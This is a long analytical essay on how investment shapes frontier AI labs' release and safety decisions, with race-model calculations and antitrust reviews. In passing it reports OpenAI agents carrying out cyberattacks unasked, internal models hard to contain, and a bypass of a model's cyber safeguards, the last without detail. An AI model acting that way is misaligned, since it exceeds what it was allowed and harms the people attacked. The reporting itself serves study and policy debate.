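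The Pentagon contract's small size helps explain why investors' frustration had so little effect. The contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was rising fast, and the company had just raised $30 billion in February. Some investors also acknowledged that by giving in, Amodei would have alienated employees and the many customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stand. The label was a bigger danger than the lost contract, because businesses provided about 80% of revenue and many of them sell to the government.

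Investors kept putting money in despite the dispute. Google signed its $10 billion purchase in March, Amazon followed in April, and in May investors bought shares at two and a half times February's valuation. An investor who stayed out in protest would have given up a large profit, and someone else would have bought the shares. A company with only three months of cash left might have made a different decision in the same dispute.

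### An investor's phone call

Amazon influenced Anthropic far more in June, apparently without meaning to. In *The week that changed AI*, a Fortune report written with Sebastian Herrera, Nolan (2026) describes how Amazon's researchers tested Anthropic's new Fable 5 model, found a way around its safeguards against cyberattacks, and told Anthropic. On 11 June, two days after the model's release, Jassy mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

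The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw its models, and then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took its most powerful models offline.

Jassy's sources say he also told Bessent he was worried about every lab's models, and nothing in the account suggests he asked for a ban. Officials were already angry with Anthropic over the Pentagon dispute. Still, Amazon had tested the model early and in depth, and its chief executive could speak to a cabinet member within hours, a combination few outsiders have. An investor that wanted to stop a release could deliberately use the same route, and no ownership cap or non-voting share would prevent it. In this case, though, Amazon put its own investment at risk a few months before Anthropic's planned listing.

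### Gulf money

Sovereign funds in the Gulf can invest billions at a time, and they answer to governments. Anthropic was wary of them at first. When the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, although a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of the shares.

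In July 2025 Wired published parts of an internal message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that he wasn't happy about it and that the money would probably enrich authoritarian leaders, but that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He also wrote that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without access to that money.

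Amodei remained opposed to building large AI data centres in the Gulf because whoever hosts them could gain control over the technology itself. A purely financial stake seemed much safer to him, though he thought an investor's implicit promise to join future rounds gives that investor some soft power. He wanted to find out how much money Anthropic could get without granting anything else, and to refuse if investors asked for anything beyond a financial stake.

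This is close to Hirschman's point about exit. The weak part of the plan is that the lab must be willing to refuse an investor, which is easier when others are waiting to buy, as they were for Anthropic. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's September 2025 round, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, joined the one in February 2026. Neither is known to have received special rights.

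OpenAI accepted both kinds of dependence. In May 2025 it announced a one-gigawatt data centre project in Abu Dhabi, and Ehsan reports that MGX and SoftBank took part in its November 2026 funding round. OpenAI was then struggling to sell all the shares it wanted to, so an investor willing to invest another large sum had become harder to replace.

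## Whether investment changes release and safety decisions

There is no public record of an investor ordering a frontier lab to release a model or cut short its safety tests. But investment can still affect these decisions indirectly. A manager may hurry a release because a funding round is coming up or a well-funded competitor is about to release a better model.

### Four routes from money to a decision

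| Route | How it works | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An investor asks for a decision and gets it | Messages, minutes or testimony that record the request, and a decision that changed afterwards |
| Anticipation | Managers do what they expect investors to want, though nobody has asked | Internal documents that weigh a release against a funding round or a share price |
| Selection | Investors put their money into labs that move fast, so cautious labs shrink or never start | Cautious labs raising less money, or at lower prices, than equally capable hasty ones |
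| Rivalry | A lab speeds up because funded competitors do, whatever its own investors think | Decisions that follow competitors' releases, and safety policies that mention competitors |

Direct requests from investors leave the clearest evidence of influence, but usually in private messages. Outsiders have read Microsoft's messages only because Elon Musk sued. It is much harder to show that a lab acted on what it expected investors to want, because a manager who hurries a release to please investors does the same thing as one who hurries it to please customers.

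Labs can also face pressure from competitors that don't depend on outside investors. In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google released Gemini 3, and Google pays for its models mostly out of its own profits. When a lab races a competitor, outside investors are responsible only if the competitor couldn't have kept up without their money. Anthropic and OpenAI needed that money to keep up, but Google didn't.

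### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, models how rivalry between developers can affect their safety decisions. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The risk depends only on the winner's safety level, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

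In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which one succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That gives the follower a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It stays behind as long as

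*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

So the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ ÷ *e*, unless its lead is larger than *e*, in which case it can be completely safe.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75%. To win, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.05, which would give it the same payoff as letting the leader win (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05). Funding changes the result in different directions, depending on who receives it:

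| What investors do | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Fund the leader, which doubles its lead | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Fund the follower, which halves the gap | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| Nothing, but the follower owns 14% of the leader | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 71% |

The last row extends the original model by assuming that the follower minds losing only because the leader gets the profits, so a 14% stake removes 14% of the follower's enmity (0.8 × 0.86 ≈ 0.69). Only the follower's stake matters, because the follower's temptation to overtake stops the leader from being careful. Google's stake in Anthropic would therefore make the race a little safer when Google is behind Anthropic and make no difference when Google is ahead.

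Owning shares helps even less if the teams distrust each other for reasons other than money. Amodei has long worried that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information. Owning OpenAI stock wouldn't settle that worry.

### What a third lab does to the risk

Investors can also pay for a new team to enter. Armstrong and colleagues derived the average risk when each team draws its capability at random, under three assumptions about what the teams know. If enmity is again 0.8, and capability can vary by as much as safety can, their formulas give:

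| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 38% | 58% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 71% |
| Everybody's capability | 59% | 69% |

A third team adds between 8 and 21 percentage points. (If capability counts for much more than cutting corners does, an extra team can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking chances.)

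The table also shows that the race is safest when the teams know nothing about where they stand, which Armstrong and colleagues considered surprising. A team that knows it is close behind also knows that it could win by cutting corners on safety. Fundraising spreads this kind of knowledge. OpenAI showed investors how its compute compared with Anthropic's, and OpenAI could read Anthropic's prospectus as easily as anyone buying shares.

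The model has one race with one winner, whereas labs release a new AI model every few months and can learn from each other's accidents. It treats safety only as a disadvantage, though a business may refuse to buy an AI system it can't trust. Capability depends on luck instead of money, and there are no regulators. All the teams are equally willing to take risks, so the model can't represent a lab that is more careful than its competitors by conviction, as Anthropic's supporters believe Anthropic is. The percentages are useless as forecasts, but the model still shows that money for a leader and money for its challengers can have opposite effects. Since 2023, investors' money has mostly narrowed the gaps between the top labs.

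### Microsoft's early test of GPT-4

The best-documented case of an investor changing how a model reached the public is from 2022. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. Late that year, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

The New York Times reported this in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had mixed results from an early version into Bing and that the joint board had not reviewed this beforehand. Kokotajlo said the joint board did nothing to stop the wider release even after it found out. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour meeting.

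Microsoft's commercial licence gave it access to OpenAI's model, so it could put the model in its own product without needing to pressure OpenAI. A company with the same licence and no shares could have done the same, so Microsoft's role is documented but doesn't fit neatly under any of the four routes.

Z Finance reports that Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI came several months late because Amodei's safety team feared that GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet trained, might reach AGI.

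### Models that the labs held back in 2026

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it shared them only with selected partners that defend computer systems against attack. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) relays Amodei's account of the decision, including his statement that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

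No investor is known to have asked for the restriction or opposed it, but some benefited from it. When Anthropic announced the programme in April as Project Glasswing, its partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which gained access to a model that most of their competitors couldn't use. These companies also run much of the world's computing infrastructure, which alone justifies including them.

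Anthropic also had a commercial reason to wait. It was short of compute that spring, and serving a large model to millions of users would have made the shortage worse. How much this affected the decision is unknown.

The restriction doesn't seem to have discouraged anyone from investing. Google, Amazon and the Series H investors all committed money between March and May, before the general release. Investors who insisted on fast releases would have had good reason to hold back their money then. But a model too dangerous to sell is also a sign that a lab has very capable models, which may have attracted investors.

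OpenAI made a similar decision in August, when it slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September it was ready to release Astra broadly, but initially limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. That same week, Anthropic updated its models to address complaints about cost and refused requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Axios presents both labs as balancing Wall Street's desire for growth against governments' desire for reassurance.

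Both labs were preparing to go public, but they chose differently, so the prospect of a listing evidently doesn't always lead to the same decision. A lab about to sell shares wants more revenue, but a cyberattack by its newest model could ruin the sale, so anticipating investors' wishes can make a manager more careful.

Keeping a model private isn't always a sign of caution, because a lab that uses its best model to build the next one gets much of the competitive benefit without selling it. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it was using an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release the model and called it one of many exploratory versions.

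### Anthropic's rewritten safety policy

Since 2023 Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what it must do before it trains or releases more dangerous models. The original version committed Anthropic to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. According to *the trust*, an essay on a personal website, Anthropic would stop under the new version only if it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was also material.

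The essay lists Anthropic's stated reasons: uncertainty about whether models had crossed the policy's thresholds was muddling the public case for safety, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest requirements would work only if the whole industry adopted them. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, put the last point more bluntly to Time magazine, saying he saw little sense in promising to stop alone while competitors raced ahead.

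OpenAI had taken a similar step earlier, in its April 2025 safety framework, which allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both labs have therefore made competitors' actions a reason to do less under their safety policies. This is direct evidence that competition affects safety decisions, though neither policy mentions investors.

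The evidence that investors played a role in the February change is indirect and weak. Anthropic closed a $30 billion round that month, but it raised money so often that almost any date would have fallen near a funding round. Financial pressure could have played a larger part under another explanation, which the essay attributes to Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic. He said that the strict commitment had put pressure on teams to play down how capable their models were. Teams would feel that pressure because stopping is expensive, and it gets more expensive every year because compute bills are due whether or not Anthropic has a new model to sell.

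Critics doubt that the race excuses the change. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI companies stalled regulation for years and so created the race that they now say leaves them no choice (Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*). If they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law, no lab would have had to be the only one keeping them. This criticism is fair to the industry but less fair to Anthropic, which has backed several state and federal safety rules, including California's SB 53.

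The Pentagon dispute broke out within days of the policy change and showed how little one lab's refusal can achieve. Hours after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department's classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) concludes that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in.

### What employees fear

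*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that in November 2026 many employees at both labs no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who described models that were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

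This account doesn't mention investors, and it describes a fear about what executives will do rather than evidence of what they have done. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had already delayed training a model.

Other employees have been more specific about the cause. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said he didn't believe the company was cutting corners on safety at the time, but according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he feared competition would eventually push even a careful lab to accept bigger risks. Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher, Marks, as saying that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

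These people work where the decisions are made, and many own stock that would lose value if their companies heeded their warnings, so their testimony deserves some weight. It is evidence that rivalry and general commercial pressure influence release and safety decisions. They mostly don't say whether the commercial pressure comes from shareholders or customers, and they may not be in a position to know.

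### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes other unusual warnings. Anthropic says its models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt that work. It also says that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned may decline, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage if one of them caused a catastrophe.

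The prospectus says much less about what Anthropic would give up to prevent such an outcome. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also found that it would not slow down alone. It would admit outside evaluators, but the rest of its plan to slow AI development depended on the whole industry. The filing presents automating AI research as essential because Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors without it.

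This is the best available evidence of anticipation, though it is still an inference. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry "must slow the pace" and that the company tried to put prudence before profit. Anthropic sounded more like an ordinary company when it addressed prospective shareholders. However, lawyers write prospectuses to avoid lawsuits, and a company that promised investors large sacrifices for safety could be sued for not making them. The difference in tone may therefore reflect securities law more than Anthropic's plans.

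Direct requests from investors seem to have little effect on Amodei. Z Finance reports that Anthropic investors complained he ignored even experienced technology executives during the Pentagon dispute, and that one investor compared him to a religious leader. When a director suggested a publicity campaign about the benefits of AI, like those Microsoft and Facebook had once run, Amodei immediately refused.

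There is also little sign that investors choose labs for being reckless. In June Axios suggested that Anthropic's duty to the public might lead some investors to discount its stock, but the shares still sold above the price range Anthropic first indicated. Safe Superintelligence, the lab Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, promised to release no products until it had built a safe superintelligence, and by April 2025 investors had valued it at $32 billion. But it had raised only about $3 billion, a small fraction of what a frontier lab spends. Investors will fund a cautious lab as a bet on a brilliant team, but they haven't yet done so on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, both of which sell products.

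### The calls to slow down

Anthropic first raised the idea of slowing AI development in June 2026, days after it filed confidentially to go public. It said that a slowdown might be good for the world, provided that its peers worldwide agreed to it and someone could enforce the agreement (Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026)).

In September Amodei called for one outright, citing AI's growing role in building its own successors and cyberattacks that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out without being asked. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to the evaluator access. Altman and Musk responded favourably.

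OpenAI followed with its own proposal, a plan by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to limit AI development across the industry. Mills quotes Altman praising the plan. Pachocki's suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It outlines a law under which the government could block the training or release of models whose safety hadn't kept up with their capabilities. The law would also require labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

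Amodei also announced two steps Anthropic would take alone. It had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, and it would try a 14-day waiting period (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. No incident prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

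Anthropic said in its prospectus that it would slow down only if other developers did too, but within five weeks it slowed down slightly on its own. It is unclear whether it decided this before or after it sold its shares, but having public shareholders didn't prevent the delay.

How much the delay cost is open to dispute. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group:

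| Measure | Full automation of AI research arrives later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work arrives later by |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figures are medians of wide distributions, and the figures for the waiting periods assume that those periods apply to every improvement from early 2027 on. Still, if the pretraining figure is roughly right, the delay cost Anthropic's shareholders little, so it is weak evidence that the company would resist them over a decision that would cost them a lot.

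Some readers doubted that the delay was real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post sharing the announcement, one person asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a public lie. The outside evaluators could check whether the delay was real, if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

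No investor is known to have influenced any of these proposals, and investors' interests in them differ. An agreed slowdown could help a lab's financial investors, since the lab would spend less on competing and newcomers would find it harder to catch up. Nvidia, which owns shares in both labs, would probably lose more in chip sales than it gained on its shares.

### Does a safer lab have to be at the frontier?

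Anthropic justifies its fundraising on safety grounds. It argues that other companies will build powerful AI whether or not it does. In its view, a lab at the frontier can study the most capable models and lead competitors to copy its careful practices by showing that they are compatible with commercial success. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Staying at the frontier costs tens of billions of dollars a year, so the lab has to raise that money.

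Some evidence suggests that labs copy each other. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Amodei also says that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He is not a neutral source, and Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. A lab that weakens its policy also makes it easier for others to weaken theirs.

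The harder question is whether those benefits outweigh the harm of adding another fast competitor. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". One commenter on StanislavKrym's post offered numbers for the choice: perhaps an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds the decisive system quickly, and 60% if anyone else does. The risk is then 20% or 40%. Let *w* be the chance that Anthropic gets there first if it competes, *y* the number of percentage points by which its example lowers the other labs' risk, and *x* the number by which its presence raises everyone's risk by speeding up the race. Competing reduces the total risk only if

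*x* < 20*w* + (1 − *w*)*y*

If Anthropic has a one in three chance of getting there first and its example has no effect on the others, *x* has to be below 6.7 points. If its example lowers their risk by 5 points, *x* has to be below 10. In the race model, a third team added between 8 and 21 points, which would cancel most or all of the benefit. Nobody has measured these quantities for real labs. The argument could be right, but confidence in it rests on guesses about *x* and *y*.

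People who disagree about Anthropic often disagree about the 20%. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks great if AI safety problems are hard but solvable with its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if its methods can't solve them. If Anthropic's models would be nearly as dangerous as its competitors', it gains almost nothing by building them first, while speeding up the race does just as much harm.

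The argument also justifies less fundraising than it appears to. Amodei accepts that the race to the top still works for a lab that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. Outside evaluators can also study the strongest models without building any, if labs give them the same access as employees. Both points support being near the frontier, but neither establishes whether raising another $50 billion would make anyone safer.

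A large lead could make the race safer, as it does in the model, but only if the leader uses it to take precautions. Anthropic did this with Mythos and, to a much smaller degree, with the November delay. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but each new compute contract makes stopping more expensive.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that no lab should make this judgement and wants governments to set the pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and considers a race for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", but he notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and posts as So8res, doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build dangerous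 technology more safely than others. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, Amodei's proposed law matters more than any change Anthropic makes to its own training schedule.

### Investors who wanted safety

Some of the earliest investors were worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's Series A and had earlier invested in DeepMind, hoped to steer the companies towards safety from the inside. In April 2023 he told Semafor that he thought this approach had failed. He considered Anthropic more concerned with safety than its competitors, but wasn't sure that anyone, including Anthropic, should be building frontier AI systems. A month earlier he had signed an open letter asking labs to pause training their largest models for six months,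 but none did.

The charitable foundation Open Philanthropy tried to get influence more directly. In 2017 it pledged $30 million to OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said it valued the chance to affect OpenAI's approach to safety and governance more than the work its money would pay for. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the same year that Helen Toner, a former employee of the foundation, joined. In 2023 she voted to fire Altman, but OpenAI's staff and Microsoft undid the firing within five days.

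Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, also said that he cared about AI safety, and in 2022 he led Anthropic's Series B, investing about $500 million in non-voting shares. When FTX collapsed later that year, the shares passed to its bankruptcy administrators, who had a duty to get the best price for FTX's creditors.

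## How competition authorities have judged these investments

Authorities in Britain, the European Union and the United States have examined the large investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. The British and EU authorities closed their reviews after deciding preliminary questions, such as whether the investor had gained enough control for merger law to apply, so they never ruled on whether the investments harmed competition.

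### How much influence counts as a merger

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review an investment that gives the investor any of three levels of control. The lowest, material influence, lets the investor affect the company's commercial strategy, for example through votes, a board seat or supplies that the company depends on. An investor with de facto control can determine that strategy without owning a majority, and one with a controlling interest has the votes to do so outright. The CMA can also review a deal that raises an investor from one level to the next.

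The company must also do enough business in the UK. In 2024 it needed UK turnover above £70 million, or it and the investor together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service. Since January 2025 the turnover threshold has been £100 million, and another test covers investors with at least a third of some UK market and more than £350 million of UK turnover. The CMA generally has four months from when a deal is completed, or from when it becomes public, to send it for an in-depth investigation.

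The European Commission has a stricter test. It reviews deals that give an investor lasting, decisive influence over a company, which usually means the power to decide or veto its budget, business plan or senior appointments. *AI Antitrust*, a survey of current cases (Bologa, 2026), notes that at least two of the companies must also normally have more than €250 million of turnover each in the EU. In June 2024 the Commission concluded that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, though it kept asking about the exclusivity clauses between them.

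German law sets a lower threshold for review, closer to Britain's. But Germany's Federal Cartel Office also decided in November 2023 that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because OpenAI had done too little business in Germany when Microsoft first gained influence over it.

In the US, Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids buying any part of a company's shares if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, even if the buyer doesn't gain control. It exempts investors who buy purely as an investment and don't use the shares to reduce competition. In the classic case, the chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of its customer General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the stake had unlawfully helped du Pont sell paint and fabrics to the carmaker. The government can therefore challenge a minority stake decades after the purchase.

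US competition authorities may not hear about an investment in an AI lab beforehand. Companies have to report large share purchases in advance only if the shares carry voting rights, so Amazon and Google probably didn't have to report buying non-voting Anthropic stock.

Section 8 of the US Clayton Act generally bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies. It doesn't clearly cover board observers, who have no vote.

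### Why Britain could not review Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. It suspected that Microsoft had gained more control by helping to bring him back. The law firm Macfarlanes points out that the CMA then took 15 months to decide whether it had the power to investigate. According to the CMA's official case timetable, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and closed the next day.

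Microsoft admitted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI at first denied this, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs. The CMA's published decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), does not identify them.

Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI. It couldn't appoint a director under the 2023 agreements, and it had never used an earlier right to do so. But the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its supply of compute. Microsoft also had influence through its licence to OpenAI's technology. In 2023, for example, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. OpenAI's new investors and its deal with Apple were evidence that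 Microsoft's influence had limits.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's return to OpenAI. Altman might not have come back without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition for his return. Testimony at the 2026 trial broadly fits this account.

The CMA found overall that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but couldn't determine OpenAI's strategy. It gave particular weight to changes announced in January 2025, six weeks before the decision, which let OpenAI get more of its compute from providers other than Microsoft.

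Microsoft's admission that it had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 helped it avoid an investigation by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The deadline for reviewing the 2019 deal had long passed, and only a rise from material influence to de facto control would have counted as a new merger. The CMA had seen no reason to investigate in 2019 because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. It also declined to investigate Microsoft's further $10 billion investment in 2023 because the level of influence hadn't changed. The CMA therefore never examined how what was then the largest investment in a frontier lab affected competition, and it stated that its decision did not mean there were no concerns.

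The CMA did accept jurisdiction over a smaller Microsoft deal. In 2024 Microsoft hired the core team of the AI start-up Inflection and gained access to its technology. According to *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, a review of these cases by the law firm Linklaters, the CMA treated this as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection did little business in Britain. If OpenAI's staff had accepted Microsoft's job offer in November 2023, the CMA could probably have reviewed that as a merger too.

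### The two decisions on Anthropic

In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA left open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because the partnership did not meet the size thresholds for review. By then, Amazon had invested $4 billion through convertible notes and become Anthropic's main cloud provider. It could advise Anthropic's management on important business questions and, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, had the right to hear first about any possible change of control at Anthropic, with time to make a counteroffer. The CMA considered that supply agreements and consultation rights could in principle add up to material influence. The partnership fell below the thresholds because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the CMA found no product for which the two companies reached a combined 25% share of supply.

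In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA did not find that the partnership gave Google material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes and no board seat. It could consult Anthropic's management, but other investors with different interests had the same or similar rights. Anthropic also had several sources of compute, money and customers. Internal documents showed frequent contact between the companies, most of it technical, and no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google.

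| Partnership | Date of decision | Material influence | Size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Left open | Failed on turnover and on share of supply |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No | Turnover too low, share of supply left open |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Yes, since 2019, but no rise to de facto control | Not reached |

The finding on Google deserves some weight, because the CMA read internal documents that outsiders can't see. But the CMA learned of Google's consultation rights only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon. Google and Anthropic had put those rights in a side letter first signed in October 2022.

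Investors may also design their stakes to avoid review. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, a commentary on the funding rounds, Siegler (2026) is convinced that investors stop short of taking control only because control would alarm regulators. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in July 2024, during the British investigation. That supports Siegler's view, but labs have their own reasons for refusing votes to a supplier that competes with them.

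### What the US study found

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over their partnership contracts and related internal documents. It used its power to study a market without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and FTC staff published the results in January 2025 as *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

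The staff combined, anonymised or blacked out confidential details, so readers often can't tell which partnership has which term:

| Subject | What the staff found |
|---|---|
| Consultation | At least one cloud company's executives could advise the lab, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions |
| Exclusivity | Several partnerships restricted what a lab could offer to, or do with, other cloud companies |
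| Spending | Labs had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud |
| Information | Cloud companies saw confidential financial data, in one case including weekly revenue trends |
| Technology | At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's |

A term in at least one partnership effectively prevented the lab from releasing a new model on its own service before the model was available on the investor's cloud, and from keeping a substantially better version for its own customers. This could delay the lab's own launch if the cloud company wasn't ready, though it didn't let the investor demand or forbid a release. It would also have given the lab less freedom to try a risky model first on a service it fully controlled.

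The documents also show that some investors closely linked their investments to cloud sales. One cloud company listed a large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if the lab couldn't pay.

The staff described three possible harms. Cloud companies might favour their partners when compute is scarce, labs might find it too difficult to change supplier, and investors might use a lab's confidential information to build competing products. There was some evidence for each. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it couldn't serve the growing number of start-ups needing short bursts of computing power. OpenAI was still moving its systems to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their first deal. One investor called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model was competitive.

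None of this proves that the partnerships reduced competition. Compute was scarce for everyone in 2023, so start-ups might have struggled to get it anyway. The staff acknowledged that they would need evidence from other companies to measure the effect, and made no finding that anyone had broken the law.

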